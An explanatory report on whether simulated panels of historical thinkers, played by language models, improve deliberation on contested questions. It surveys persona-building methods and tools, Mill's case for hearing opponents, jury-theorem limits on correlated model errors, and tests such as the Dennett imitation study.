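# Can simulated panels of historical thinkers improve deliberation on contested questions?

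## What a simulated panel is and how one is built

In a simulated panel, one or more language models play a set of characters, often famous thinkers, who answer the same question and may reply to one another. For example, a user might ask whether hospitals should ration scarce equipment by lottery and receive separate answers in the style of Aristotle, Marx and Mill, sometimes followed by a summary of what the three agree on. The people who build these panels intend them mainly for contested questions, on which informed people disagree and which no agreed method can settle. They hope a panel will help the user deliberate, meaning to weigh reasons for and against before forming or revising a judgement.

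The idea of a simulated panel comes from the dialogue of the dead, a literary form that Lucian wrote in antiquity. The form became popular again in Europe in the 17th century, and Walter Savage Landor took it up in the 1820s. The simulated panel's nearest modern relative is *Meeting of Minds*, Steve Allen's American television series, which ran from 1977 to 1981. Actors played figures such as Plato, Darwin and Marx on a talk show and spoke the real people's words as far as the script allowed.

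### How a language model comes to speak as someone

Allen's actors had a script, but a language model has only the text in front of it and what it learned in training. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue the worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs something like a model of Obama, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it needs to model the goals and writing styles of the people arguing. The researchers call these characters personas. This report uses the word for any character that a language model is instructed or trained to speak as.

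In a second stage, developers train the model on dialogues, rewarding helpful and accurate replies, until it reliably plays one character, the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a plain-language version of the same account, describes the user as talking to a character in a story that the AI writes. The researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains, but it does explain why a model can respond as Aristotle when asked, since it could play characters before it was trained to be an assistant.

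A model's role is less fixed than that of an actor with a script. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the model keeps open a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far and narrows that range as the conversation continues, much like a performer in improvised theatre. The prompt "you are Aristotle" therefore makes some continuations more likely than others, rather than retrieving a stored copy of Aristotle. Student summaries and quotation websites presumably influence those continuations, along with the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

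### Four ways to make a persona

The easiest method is a written instruction. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) used about the shortest one possible, which was to speak as this person and answer as this person would. Longer instructions spell out the thinker's doctrine. The software company K-Dense publishes one for David Hume, called *david-hume*, that lists five core principles and attaches a piece of advice to each. The advice turns Hume's descriptions of how minds work into guidance on what to do. For example, his view that we believe in causes out of habit becomes a rule never to assume a logically necessary connection between events, and his remark that reason is the slave of the passions becomes a tip that anyone who wants to motivate people should appeal to sentiment.

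K-Dense's *mimeo* describes a program that writes such files automatically, so no Hume scholar need be involved. The program searches the web for a person's essays, interviews, books and letters, keeps up to 25 sources by default, and has a language model extract principles and quotations from each. It then merges duplicates, ranks ideas by how many sources repeat them, removes any quotation that does not appear in the source text, and writes up the rest. Ranking by repetition favours a thinker's most famous ideas over the qualifications that a specialist would insist on. The quotation check only confirms that a sentence appears in a source the program fetched, so a saying that a website wrongly credits to Hume would pass.

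An instruction works with almost any model and costs next to nothing, but its effect wears off. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that characters tend to break role in long conversations or when the scene changes, and concludes that instructions about style are not enough.

A builder can also put the person's real words into the prompt, either as a fixed set of example answers or through retrieval, in which a program finds the passages most relevant to each new question and adds them to the prompt. Li and colleagues compared these methods on public figures with long records of interviews, using the older interviews to build each persona and the most recent fifth to test it. Their main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 questions. GPT-4.1 played every persona, and three other models graded the answers. The table shows the grades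 from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scores on a multiple-choice test that needed no judge.

| What the model received | Similarity to the real answer (1–5) | Answers contradicting known facts | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.21 | 19.9% | 85.9% |
| Name and Wikipedia profile | 2.17 | 20.1% | 86.0% |
| 100 past answers, retrieved for relevance | 2.61 | 14.9% | 87.7% |
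| 1,000 past answers in date order | 2.62 | 12.4% | 89.3% |

Adding the biography barely helped, probably because the model already knew what was in it. Adding the person's real answers did help. Retrieved answers brought the model's replies as close to the person's own as a batch ten times the size, though the larger batch was better at preventing contradictions. None of the gains was large. A score of 3 meant moderate overlap with what the person really said, and no method scored that high with this judge or with Gemini. GPT-4o, which scored more generously, gave the best method 3.54.

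Both methods require a longer prompt for every question and, above all, an archive. Those 100 people had an average of 1,375 recorded exchanges each. When Li and colleagues extended three of the simpler methods to all 1,000 people in their collection, most of whom had less recorded material, contradictions rose by roughly 27 to 40 per cent. Aristotle left no interviews, so anyone simulating him must retrieve passages from treatises that address questions other than the user's.

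Fine-tuning, the most expensive method, means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as one author's works. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes Character-LLM, a system with a separate model for each historical figure. Each model was trained on 1,000 to 2,000 scenes, including a few "protective" ones meant to stop the figure from talking about things after its time. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers trained a separate model for each of 30 living writers, and cited the cost of buying the books and training the models as one reason for stopping at 30. Each training example paired a passage with its summary and an instruction to write the summary's content in the author's voice. A model can learn a great deal about an author's voice from this training, but has less opportunity to learn what the author would think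 about something new.

Li and colleagues found a similar split when they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each of their 100 people. The personality a judge inferred from the answers matched the real one a little better than when the same model had 100 example answers in its prompt (77.8 against 74.8 per cent), but contradictions rose from 13.8 to 16.6 per cent. They conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. However, the fine-tuned models also did better on multiple-choice questions (79.0 against 75.4 per cent), which doesn't fit that conclusion well. A larger model might also retain more facts.

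### One panel run, step by step

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) documents a panel in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Zohny's program, ADEPT, has six personas discuss who should get a ventilator when an English health system has 32 machines and 58 eligible patients. Some personas represent ethical positions, such as consequentialism, and others represent people with a stake in the decision, such as an intensive-care nurse. 0xNyk's *Council of High Intelligence* (2026), a free program, has 18 personas based on named thinkers, most of them historical. SkillsMP hosts a public copy of its instructions under the title *council*. Both programs go through roughly the same stages, and at every stage someone makes a choice that affects the output.

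It begins with the question. Zohny wrote the scenario and four allocation rules:

- rank patients by prognosis, reassess after 48 hours, and allow doctors to move a ventilator to someone else;
- rank by prognosis and settle ties by a lottery weighted towards deprived areas and health-service staff;
- allocate once, and never withdraw a machine for another patient's sake;
- rank by prognosis, with extra points for essential workers.

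The personas could vote only for one of these. During the discussion, the disability-rights advocate sketched a different protocol and the nurse proposed a blend, but the ballot included neither. 0xNyk leaves the answers open and has each persona first restate the question in its own terms, to check whether the user has asked the right one.

The next step is to define the panel's members. Zohny gives each persona a guiding principle, criteria for deciding and a list of "forbidden moves", which are lines of reasoning it should avoid. The list keeps a Kantian recognisably Kantian, but it also settles in advance which arguments can change the persona's position. Users of 0xNyk's program can pick their own members or take a ready-made trio, which for ethics is Marcus Aurelius, Socrates and Lao Tzu. Neither Kant nor Mill is among the program's 18 members, so a user with a moral problem will not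 hear from the best-known advocate of duty or of utility unless someone adds them. The designer or user also chooses which model plays each member. Zohny used OpenAI's o3 for all of them, while 0xNyk spreads the members over several companies' models, where the user has access to them, to avoid "costume changes on one model".

The members next give their first answers, ideally without seeing anyone else's, since a member that has read the others may simply follow them. 0xNyk has them answer in parallel, in at most 400 words. Under the instructions, each member should see only the problem, but the prompt also includes every member's restatement of the problem, so the members have some influence on each other before they first answer.

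The designer has the most influence over how the panel members reply to one another. Zohny's personas exchange rebuttals. In 0xNyk's council, members read one another's answers under labels such as "Member A", must say whom they most disagree with, and may change position only if they can name the flaw in their earlier argument. If fewer than two members raise distinct objections, the program prompts them for more, on the grounds that the council "requires dissent for quality". If more than 70 per cent agree, two of them must assume that the majority is wrong and argue the alternative.

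Such rules counter the tendency of simulated debaters to converge without being asked to. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports this tendency across 362 debates between copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, under a neutral moderator. Positions drew closer in seven rounds than in three, and the moderator's setting could also change the outcome. Adding rounds may therefore add agreement, while requiring dissent will produce objections whether or not the persona had any to offer. A reader who saw only the final verdict could not tell whether an objection arose in the discussion or was required by the program.

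The last step is to produce a result. Zohny's personas vote by secret ballot and give their reasons, and then a "summariser", another model call with a neutral brief, writes a single page. In 0xNyk's program, each member states a final position in 100 words, and a separate "Chairman" that took no part in the debate writes the verdict to a fixed template, with unresolved questions at the top. The project's description also includes a rule for breaking ties, a two-thirds majority that gives more weight to experts in the relevant field, so someone has to decide which thinkers count as experts on the question. Anyone can check a vote count. Many users will read only the written summary, though, and it depends on a model's judgement about which remarks make the same point and which can be left out.

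### Three tools

K-Dense's own panel is much larger and simpler. K-Dense's *Pantheon* offers 80 personas, in four groups of 20, of philosophers, scientists, company founders and AI researchers. Many are of living people. All 80 answer a question in parallel, with links to web sources, and the program then writes a closing "consensus". K-Dense's *Introducing Pantheon* shows a run on whether eating less is worth doing for a longer life. The closing text covered what the panel broadly agreed on, where it divided and what to do next, including a modest cut in calories and some monitoring. K-Dense describes no round of replies, so the program assembles the "argument" between the personas from their separate answers.

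K-Dense calls the replies "style-transfers", tells users not to attribute them to the real people and warns against relying on the panel for facts. It also says that the personas come from each person's public writing, which is hard to reconcile with including Hypatia of Alexandria, since none of her philosophical writing survives.

Humy sells to schools, and its page, *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers*, advertises more than 1,200 historical figures and panels of up to ten in one chat. Humy promises that every quotation comes from a real document and opens the page it came from, though elsewhere it describes answers from documents as a feature of figures "built on an archive of primary sources". Pupils are supposed to question the figures and catch the AI's mistakes, rather than ask a panel for a ruling. Even so, a genuine quotation can appear in an answer to a question its author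 never considered.

Silicon Symposium is a hobby project that Dima Timofeev built and Chibana, a contributor, describes in *Letting Philosophers Argue Through LLMs*. Each philosopher runs on a different model on the user's own computer. The original pair was Nietzsche on Google's Gemma and Heidegger on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Chibana added debates between Aquinas and Hume on God, Aristotle and Nietzsche on ethics, and the early and late Wittgenstein. The two philosophers argue with each other, and Chibana mentions no vote or verdict. He thinks the exchanges are often good enough to pass for a decent seminar, but says the models sometimes lose track of the argument or produce "generic philosophy-class pablum".

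### Faithful, independent, useful

Praise for tools like these tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question about a simulated panel is whether each member is faithful, that is, how closely its answers match those the real person gave or would give. Testing this requires comparing the persona's answers with the person's own words, preferably words the model cannot have seen. Buchner (2024), in *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents*, used instructions and retrieval to build personas of historical figures, had them hold a political debate, and found the impersonations convincing based on five people's opinions and a personality test. But a reader who knows Marx only from a few quotations will be convinced by a persona built from those same quotations, so such impressions are not enough to show that a persona is faithful.

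Another question is whether the members are independent. Six faithful personas on one model can still share that model's mistakes. If the model gets a survival rate wrong, the nurse and the consequentialist will both argue from the wrong figure, and their agreement about it adds little evidence. Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors. Using different models, as Timofeev does, may reduce them, but it doesn't make the Heidegger persona sound more like him.

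Whether the user reasons better is a separate question from the other two. A crude simulation of Hume may still lead someone to notice that they have taken a cause for granted. Even an excellent panel may leave its user worse off if they read the consensus and stop thinking, which is more likely when the consensus is published as a verdict. Testing this requires comparing people who used a panel with people who had a single answer or a plain list of arguments. K-Dense invites its users to judge whether the disagreement made the final answer sharper, and calls that "the experiment". It is a weak experiment, because people who have just read 80 confident replies are in a poor position to judge whether their own thinking has improved.

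## Why a panel might help, and what the argument for it assumes

The argument for consulting a simulated panel starts from the claim that people judge a contested question better once they have met the strongest case against their own view. Few people can consult a Marxist, a Stoic and a utilitarian, but a language model can play all three. The argument also assumes that several distinct thinkers will raise more points than a single adviser would, and that if such different thinkers agree on something, the user has extra reason to believe it. Philosophers have defended most of these steps. The last step, about agreement, is the weakest and the only one that can be examined mathematically.

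### Hearing it from a believer

The classic defence of listening to one's opponents is John Stuart Mill's *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that a student of geometry can learn the proofs and ignore dissenters, because there is nothing to be said for the wrong side. In morals, politics and religion, he says, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, and defending an opinion consists mostly of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals. People who cannot do that have no ground for preferring their own opinion, even if it is correct.

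Mill adds that people must hear the other side's arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who are trying as hard as they can to win. Hearing them from one's own teachers, with the refutations attached, is not enough. Simulated panels have difficulty meeting this condition, because nobody would consider a program a convinced Marxist if it could argue for Hayek five minutes later.

A defender of panels can point to Mill's next claim, that if an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. Later in the chapter he wishes for "some contrivance" that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid to a learner as a real opponent eager to convert them would. A chatbot playing Marx is a fairly literal version of this. However, Mill offers both ideas as substitutes for opponents who no longer exist,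 and a contested question still has opponents. Where real dissenters exist, he thinks it absurd to do without them. His argument therefore supports a panel only when people can't reach anyone who holds the opposing view. Dead thinkers can't be reached, and in practice most people making up their minds alone can't reach living dissenters either.

Personas don't believe what they argue, and how much this matters depends on what belief contributes to a discussion. Believers usually know the best arguments for their side, and a persona built from a thinker's own writings might reproduce those well. Believers also refuse to give way when a discussion turns against them, which personas probably do less reliably, since simulated debaters tend to drift towards agreement. A speaker's belief may also affect the listener, and psychologists have tested this on people.

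Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Some groups did not know the advocate's real opinion, while others knew that it matched or contradicted the assigned position. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of these advocates. An earlier comparison had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to bolster their initial view. If even an advocate who agrees with the assigned position is less stimulating than a real dissenter, the problem may be that the group knows the advocate is playing a role, as it would with a simulated persona.

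In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains the difference by saying that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a lone challenger frees the rest of a group to think even when the challenger is wrong. An inaccurate simulation of Hume might therefore still help a group, although a person consulting a panel alone has no majority to be freed from. These experiments studied people in a room with other people, and users may react differently to a machine that never claimed to believe anything.

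Mill also saw a danger in the disputations of medieval universities. They forced students to understand both sides, but they took their premises from authority instead of reason, which he calls an incurable defect. A panel of famous thinkers invites the same mistake, since someone might support rationing ventilators by merit just because the simulated Aristotle does.

Mill thought that one opponent is seldom enough, because conflicting doctrines usually share the truth between them. In his example, Rousseau was on the whole further from the truth than his 18th-century opponents, but he held truths that they lacked. Mill also thought that very few minds can combine such opposites impartially, so they have to be combined through a struggle between committed partisans. His argument strongly supports a panel of one-sided personas, but it gives little support to a program that writes the synthesis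 itself.

### From one Socrates to many mentors

In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an artificial assistant that would question its users much as Socrates questioned Athenian citizens. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the design under the name SocrAI, in response to earlier proposals in which the user picks values and a machine works out what they imply. Lara objects that such a user only accepts or rejects the result, need not understand how the advice follows from the values, and, without the machine, would decide no better than before.

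A SocrAI user starts by offering a tentative answer to a moral problem. The assistant asks whether the facts support the answer, what its key terms mean, whether the argument is valid and what the main ethical theories imply about it. It can also warn the user about physical or mental states that impair judgement, and it gives practice in imagining how other people think and feel. The user then defends or revises the answer. The assistant enforces standards of reasoning but takes no side on substantive values, partly because people will accept correction more readily if they don't suspect it of steering them towards a doctrine.

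People might not put up with being questioned this way. Lara admits that in Plato's early dialogues the people being questioned often become tense and hostile. He replies that people respond better to a questioner who claims no special knowledge and only helps them bring out their own. But he ultimately expects the assistant to suit people who already agree with Socrates that an unexamined life is not worth living. This is a large concession, since those people presumably need the assistant least.

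Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, share the aim of training the user's judgement. They first argue that nobody should want a moral oracle, a machine that simply delivers right answers. People could not tell whether its answers were right unless they already knew what was right. Their own judgement, which is their only means of catching the machine's mistakes, would also weaken from lack of practice. Patients do trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, but doctors acquire a track record as patients recover or fail to recover, and a moral oracle would have nothing comparable.

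Volkman and Gabriels also think that an answer without reasons leaves out much of what matters. They cite experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who gave people a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, with consent and contraception. Most people condemned it, and many stuck to their verdict even after all their attempts to justify it had failed. It is hard to say what an oracle should answer here, but there is a clear difference between someone who can explain and defend a view of the case and someone who can't, and being given a verdict doesn't provide that ability.

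Lara could agree so far, but Volkman and Gabriels disagree with Lara about neutrality. They point out that the real Socrates had views and argued for them: "He was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." Their objection points to a dilemma for anyone who designs a single adviser. If the adviser only helps users to be consistent, a user with bad values will become more consistently bad. If it has substantive values of its own, it steers everyone towards them, and it becomes an oracle again for users who don't share them.

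Volkman and Gabriels's solution to this problem is to have many advisers. Each "AI mentor" learns one wisdom tradition and argues from it, so a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius can dispute with the user and with each other. The collection comes close to neutrality even though no single mentor is neutral, much as scientists each favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose the bias. They compare a mentor to an interactive book and the set to a library. The user remains in charge as co-author and editor of the transcript. Developers could add mentors one at a time, including rival mentors from the same tradition.

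Volkman and Gabriels anticipate the objection that a "bewildering array" of perspectives makes moral improvement harder. They accept this, replying that the proper role of the philosopher is to make things harder and that a conversation may rightly end in puzzlement. This is a good reply for a philosophy student, but it is less help to a hospital committee that needs a ventilator policy by Friday. A bewildered user might also side with whichever mentor they already agreed with, so that the variety would achieve nothing.

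Another objection, from *Limitations of Computational Morality*, is that hopes for moral enhancement by AI assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. Most of this objection doesn't apply to Volkman and Gabriels, because their mentors need only be worth arguing with. The two insist that the mentors are tools, and they leave it as an empirical question whether talking to them improves anyone. But a program called Confucius gets some of Confucius's authority from the name, whatever its designers intend. Someone also has to choose which thinkers to include, and the ready-made council described earlier, which has neither Kant nor Mill, shows how much can depend on that choice.

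This proposal includes no vote or closing consensus. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, likewise want artificial advisers to inspire people rather than tell them how to act. A program that ends with a verdict therefore needs a further argument that agreement among its members is evidence.

### When agreement is evidence

The usual support for that idea is the wisdom of crowds: the average of many guesses is often better than most of the guesses. Its best-known mathematical statement is Lu Hong and Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, in which the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people estimate 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so its squared error is 1, which equals their average squared error of 15 minus the variance of 14.

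| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (10) | Squared distance from the average (11) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 25 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 25 | 16 |
| Mean of the column | 15 | 14 |

The average misses the truth by 1, so its squared error is 1, which equals 15 − 14. The group does well because one member guessed too low, two guessed too high, and their errors largely cancelled.

The proof splits each member's error into two parts: the member's estimate minus the group average, plus that average minus the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over all members, the cross-term vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero. This leaves the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the group average. The result holds for any set of numbers, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the estimates need not even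 be independent.

Romaniega (2023) shows in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that more diversity does not necessarily mean less error, because changing one estimate changes both terms on the right-hand side. If the person who said 15 had said 24, the variance would have risen from 14 to 56, but the average squared error would have risen from 15 to 72, and the group's squared error would have risen from 1 to 16. Romaniega points out that Page overlooked this in a lecture, where he blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he says that picking the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate. By the same reasoning, adding Nietzsche to a panel for variety will help only if his errors offset the others' errors.

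Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the corresponding result for votes. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not guarantee this independence. Voters who have never met may still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes lead them into the same mistakes. Zohny's six personas voted in secret, but the model that generated them all was a common cause of their votes.

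A simple formula gives the size of the loss. If n members make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two members' errors is r, then the group counts as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voices. The reasoning is that averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, whereas with correlated estimates the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original value. The formula gives the number of independent members that would have done equally well. When r is 0, everyone counts in full. When r is 1, the whole group counts as one person. With r = 0.5, six members count as about 1.7 voices and eighty members, the number in K-Dense's Pantheon, as about 2.0. No panel, however large, can exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Statisticians have known about this for a long time. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from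 Dependent Sources*, already described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models, at least on some tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used models to check product labels for online shops, measured 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Giving a model a new prompt added little compared with adding a new family. This is discouraging for panels because a persona is usually just a new prompt.

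In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8. The models' majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 94 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, well above their overall rate but far below the near-certainty expected from nine independent voters who agree.

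*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones even when all ten agreed. None of these judges was playing a philosopher, and r might be lower for personas whose instructions make them disagree. But disagreement doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. A Kantian persona and a utilitarian one can reach opposite conclusions while relying on the same false survival rate.

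Perhaps discussion makes up for some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry conjectures that deliberation usually makes each voter more competent, even though it also gives voters more shared influences. When people deliberate, much of the benefit comes from pooling what each person knows. Six personas on one model have much less to pool. Still, different prompts may bring out different parts of what the model learned, and retrieval can give each persona texts that the others lack.

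### Questions without an answer key

All of this mathematics assumes that the question has a right answer. The diversity theorem includes the true value, and r is a correlation between errors, which can't exist without a right answer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of such results.

Someone who believes in moral facts will say that the assumption holds for moral questions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the assumption easier to satisfy by allowing the standard of correctness to be a social fact, as long as it does not depend on the group's own procedure. The entry also suggests that political questions are often ambiguous rather than unanswerable. "Which candidate is best?" may mean best for the public good or best at satisfying voters' preferences. Separating such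 meanings makes some contested questions easier to answer. For example, which ventilator rule would save the most lives is a factual question, so a panel's errors about it can in principle be counted, and they can correlate or cancel out.

The questions that remain after the splitting are harder. Suppose there is a fact about whether saving the most lives matters more than giving everyone an equal chance. There is no agreed method for discovering it, so nobody can score the panel members' past answers. Without scores, nobody can tell whether the members do better than chance or how strongly their errors correlate. The theorems might therefore apply to such a panel without giving its user any reason to trust the majority.

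A related theorem by Hong and Page has a similar problem. People often cite it as proof that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. As Romaniega explains, the theorem assumes that all the members rank possible solutions the same way, so that each can continue from where the last got stuck and everyone will recognise an improvement. But political philosophers such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus treat reasonable disagreement about values as a permanent feature of a free society. Aristotle, Marx and Mill disagree about what would count as an improvement, so one may well reverse a change that another considers progress.

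Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for most of what these panels do. Volkman and Gabriels would judge users as teachers judge philosophy students, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of their contributions to the conversation. These standards are sensible but hard to apply consistently, and researchers can assess much the same qualities with narrower measures.

One way to measure whether a panel helps is to count the relevant considerations a person can name before and after using it. The count should exclude repetitions and weight considerations by importance, or it will favour panels that simply say more. Shared blind spots affect this measure differently, because only one member needs to raise a point. If each of six personas independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a rule's effect on disabled patients, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will.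 If they share a model that leads them all to mention the effect or all to miss it, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

How well users understand opposing views is closer to what Mill cared about than how many objections they can list. To test this understanding, a researcher can ask users to write the case against their own position, then ask people who hold the opposing view whether it states their view fairly. This can identify a user who lists five objections but misunderstands all of them, which a count would miss.

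Changes of mind are harder to interpret, since a person who keeps their opinion after hearing good objections may have deliberated well. Researchers should look at the reasons people give. A user who says "I hadn't considered that the lottery treats a 90 per cent chance of survival like a 10 per cent one" is describing their own thinking, while one who says "Most of the panel was against it" is deferring to the panel. 0xNyk's council already requires its personas to name the flaw in their earlier argument before they change position, and researchers could hold users to the same rule. They should also repeat the questions some weeks later without the program, since Lara objected that users of earlier advisers would learn nothing they could apply alone.

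### What a panel has to beat

A panel can look good simply because it is compared with a weak baseline. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels of models compared them with their average member. A panel that averages numerical estimates can never do worse than that, because the variance in the diversity theorem is never negative. Kohli's panel scored slightly higher than its best member on one dataset (72.0 per cent against 71.8), but lower on the other two (77.7 against 84.2 and 88.7 against 91.2). Identifying the best member requires an answer key, so a panel on a contested question has to be compared with something else.

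The obvious alternative to a panel is to ask the same model, in a single request, for the strongest case on each side and the best reply to each. This costs much less to run and meets Mill's fallback condition about as well, since it also supplies the arguments of a skilful devil's advocate. If both versions use the same model and produce about the same amount of text, any difference in their effect on users must come from the personas and their exchanges. One reason to expect a difference is that a thinker's views are connected, so a persona of Mill has to reconcile its position on ventilators with what Mill wrote about liberty and happiness. A list of pros and cons has no such constraint. Users may also find an argument easier to remember, or to argue with, when it comes from a character. But they may also accept a weak argument because of the name attached to it, and only a test can show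 which effect is larger.

The other alternative to a panel is to read the thinkers' own writing. Someone who reads *On Liberty* gets the argument from a person who believed it, with the qualifications he thought it needed. But Mill himself complained that people who learn only from teachers and books aren't compelled to hear both sides. A book also can't reply to a reader who has misunderstood it. Volkman and Gabriels are hopeful about interactive mentors largely because such mentors can reply.

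Reading also takes longer, so a fair trial would give both groups the same amount of time, such as an hour with the panel or an hour with well-chosen extracts from the same authors. The extracts won't mention ventilators, so readers will have to work out for themselves how the ideas apply, which could leave them with fewer points to list but a better grasp of each. If that happened, a panel might still be worth consulting first, to find out whom to read.

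## Tests of simulated thinkers against the real person's words

The best-known test of a simulated philosopher compared a model's answers with those of a living philosopher, Daniel Dennett. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions on subjects he was known for, such as free will, the self and whether a robot could have beliefs. The researchers put the same questions to the model, with no instructions beyond labels that made each question look like part of an interview with Dennett. They kept four answers per question, discarding answers that were too short, one that discussed Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality.

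Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's. Dennett or Strasser nominated 25 experts on Dennett's work, another 302 participants came from Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 98 were paid online participants with degrees, most of whom had never heard of Dennett. The experts and blog participants also rated how much each answer sounded like Dennett, while the paid participants rated how much it sounded like a real philosopher.

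| Group | Picked Dennett's answer | Rating of Dennett's answers (1–5) | Rating of the model's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts (25) | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers (302) | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Paid participants (98) | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would give 20 per cent, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would reach at least 80. The experts' score of 51 per cent slightly exaggerates their confusion, because they had to pick one answer out of five, and they generally rated the real answers higher than the model's. But they also had a clue on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used surnames. The experts did best on those two questions and averaged 44 per cent on the other eight.

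Experts judge whether an answer sounds like Dennett by what they expect of him, and they get those expectations from the same books that the model was trained on. Asked about robots, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents. Only five of the 25 experts picked this answer as his. Eleven picked one in which the model said that some existing robots already have beliefs, which fits some of Dennett's early work rather well. The model's answer was arguably closer to his published views than his own answer was, and Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence granting chess computers a very limited kind of agency.

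Eleven experts also preferred a machine answer on free will, which called the question huge and complex and observed that one kind of freedom is not being physically constrained. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism often make this point about constraint. Dennett and Hume both held that view, so a panel that includes both would need to tell them apart. A convincing paragraph therefore shows that a model has the style and the general school right, but not that it has the thinker's particular view. Nor does it show that the model itself in any sense believes that view, which *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* investigates by other means.

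Nine of the model's 40 answers were not chosen as Dennett's by any expert, including one that compared mistreating a chimpanzee to mistreating a stone. Another called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts rated that answer 1.20 out of 5, but the paid participants gave it 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's real answers. Most people who consult a simulated panel will know its members about as well as the paid participants knew Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that the model did not reliably represent his views, and they advised caution about releasing such models even with the author's permission.

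Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, still relies on the GPT-3 result when it discusses imitations of philosophers. An exact repeat is no longer possible, because Dennett died in 2024 and his ten answers are online, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Impressions and reading tests

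Buchner's Vienna thesis tested a harder case, in which dead figures debated later issues. GPT-4 played Churchill, Marx and Machiavelli, and five people who knew some history each read three debates: one on a topic they chose, one on climate change and one on economic recession. The raters liked the personas' style, which four of the five called very accurate in the debates on their chosen topics. But three of the five rated the way the personas adapted the men's views to modern problems as only moderately good, both in those debates and in the ones on climate change.

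The recession debate did best, and several raters thought this was because the three men had faced recessions in their own lifetimes. This would fit with personas doing better on questions where the person left a recorded position than on questions where the persona has to infer one. With only five raters and one shared debate per topic, the result could also be due to chance.

The raters had no true answer to compare the debates with. One especially enjoyed a speech in which Machiavelli calls for a state-sponsored venture fund, because it "really resembles my view of Machiavelli". The personality test has a similar weakness. The Machiavelli persona scored low on agreeableness, which fits his popular reputation, but Buchner acknowledges that there are no results from the real men to check against.

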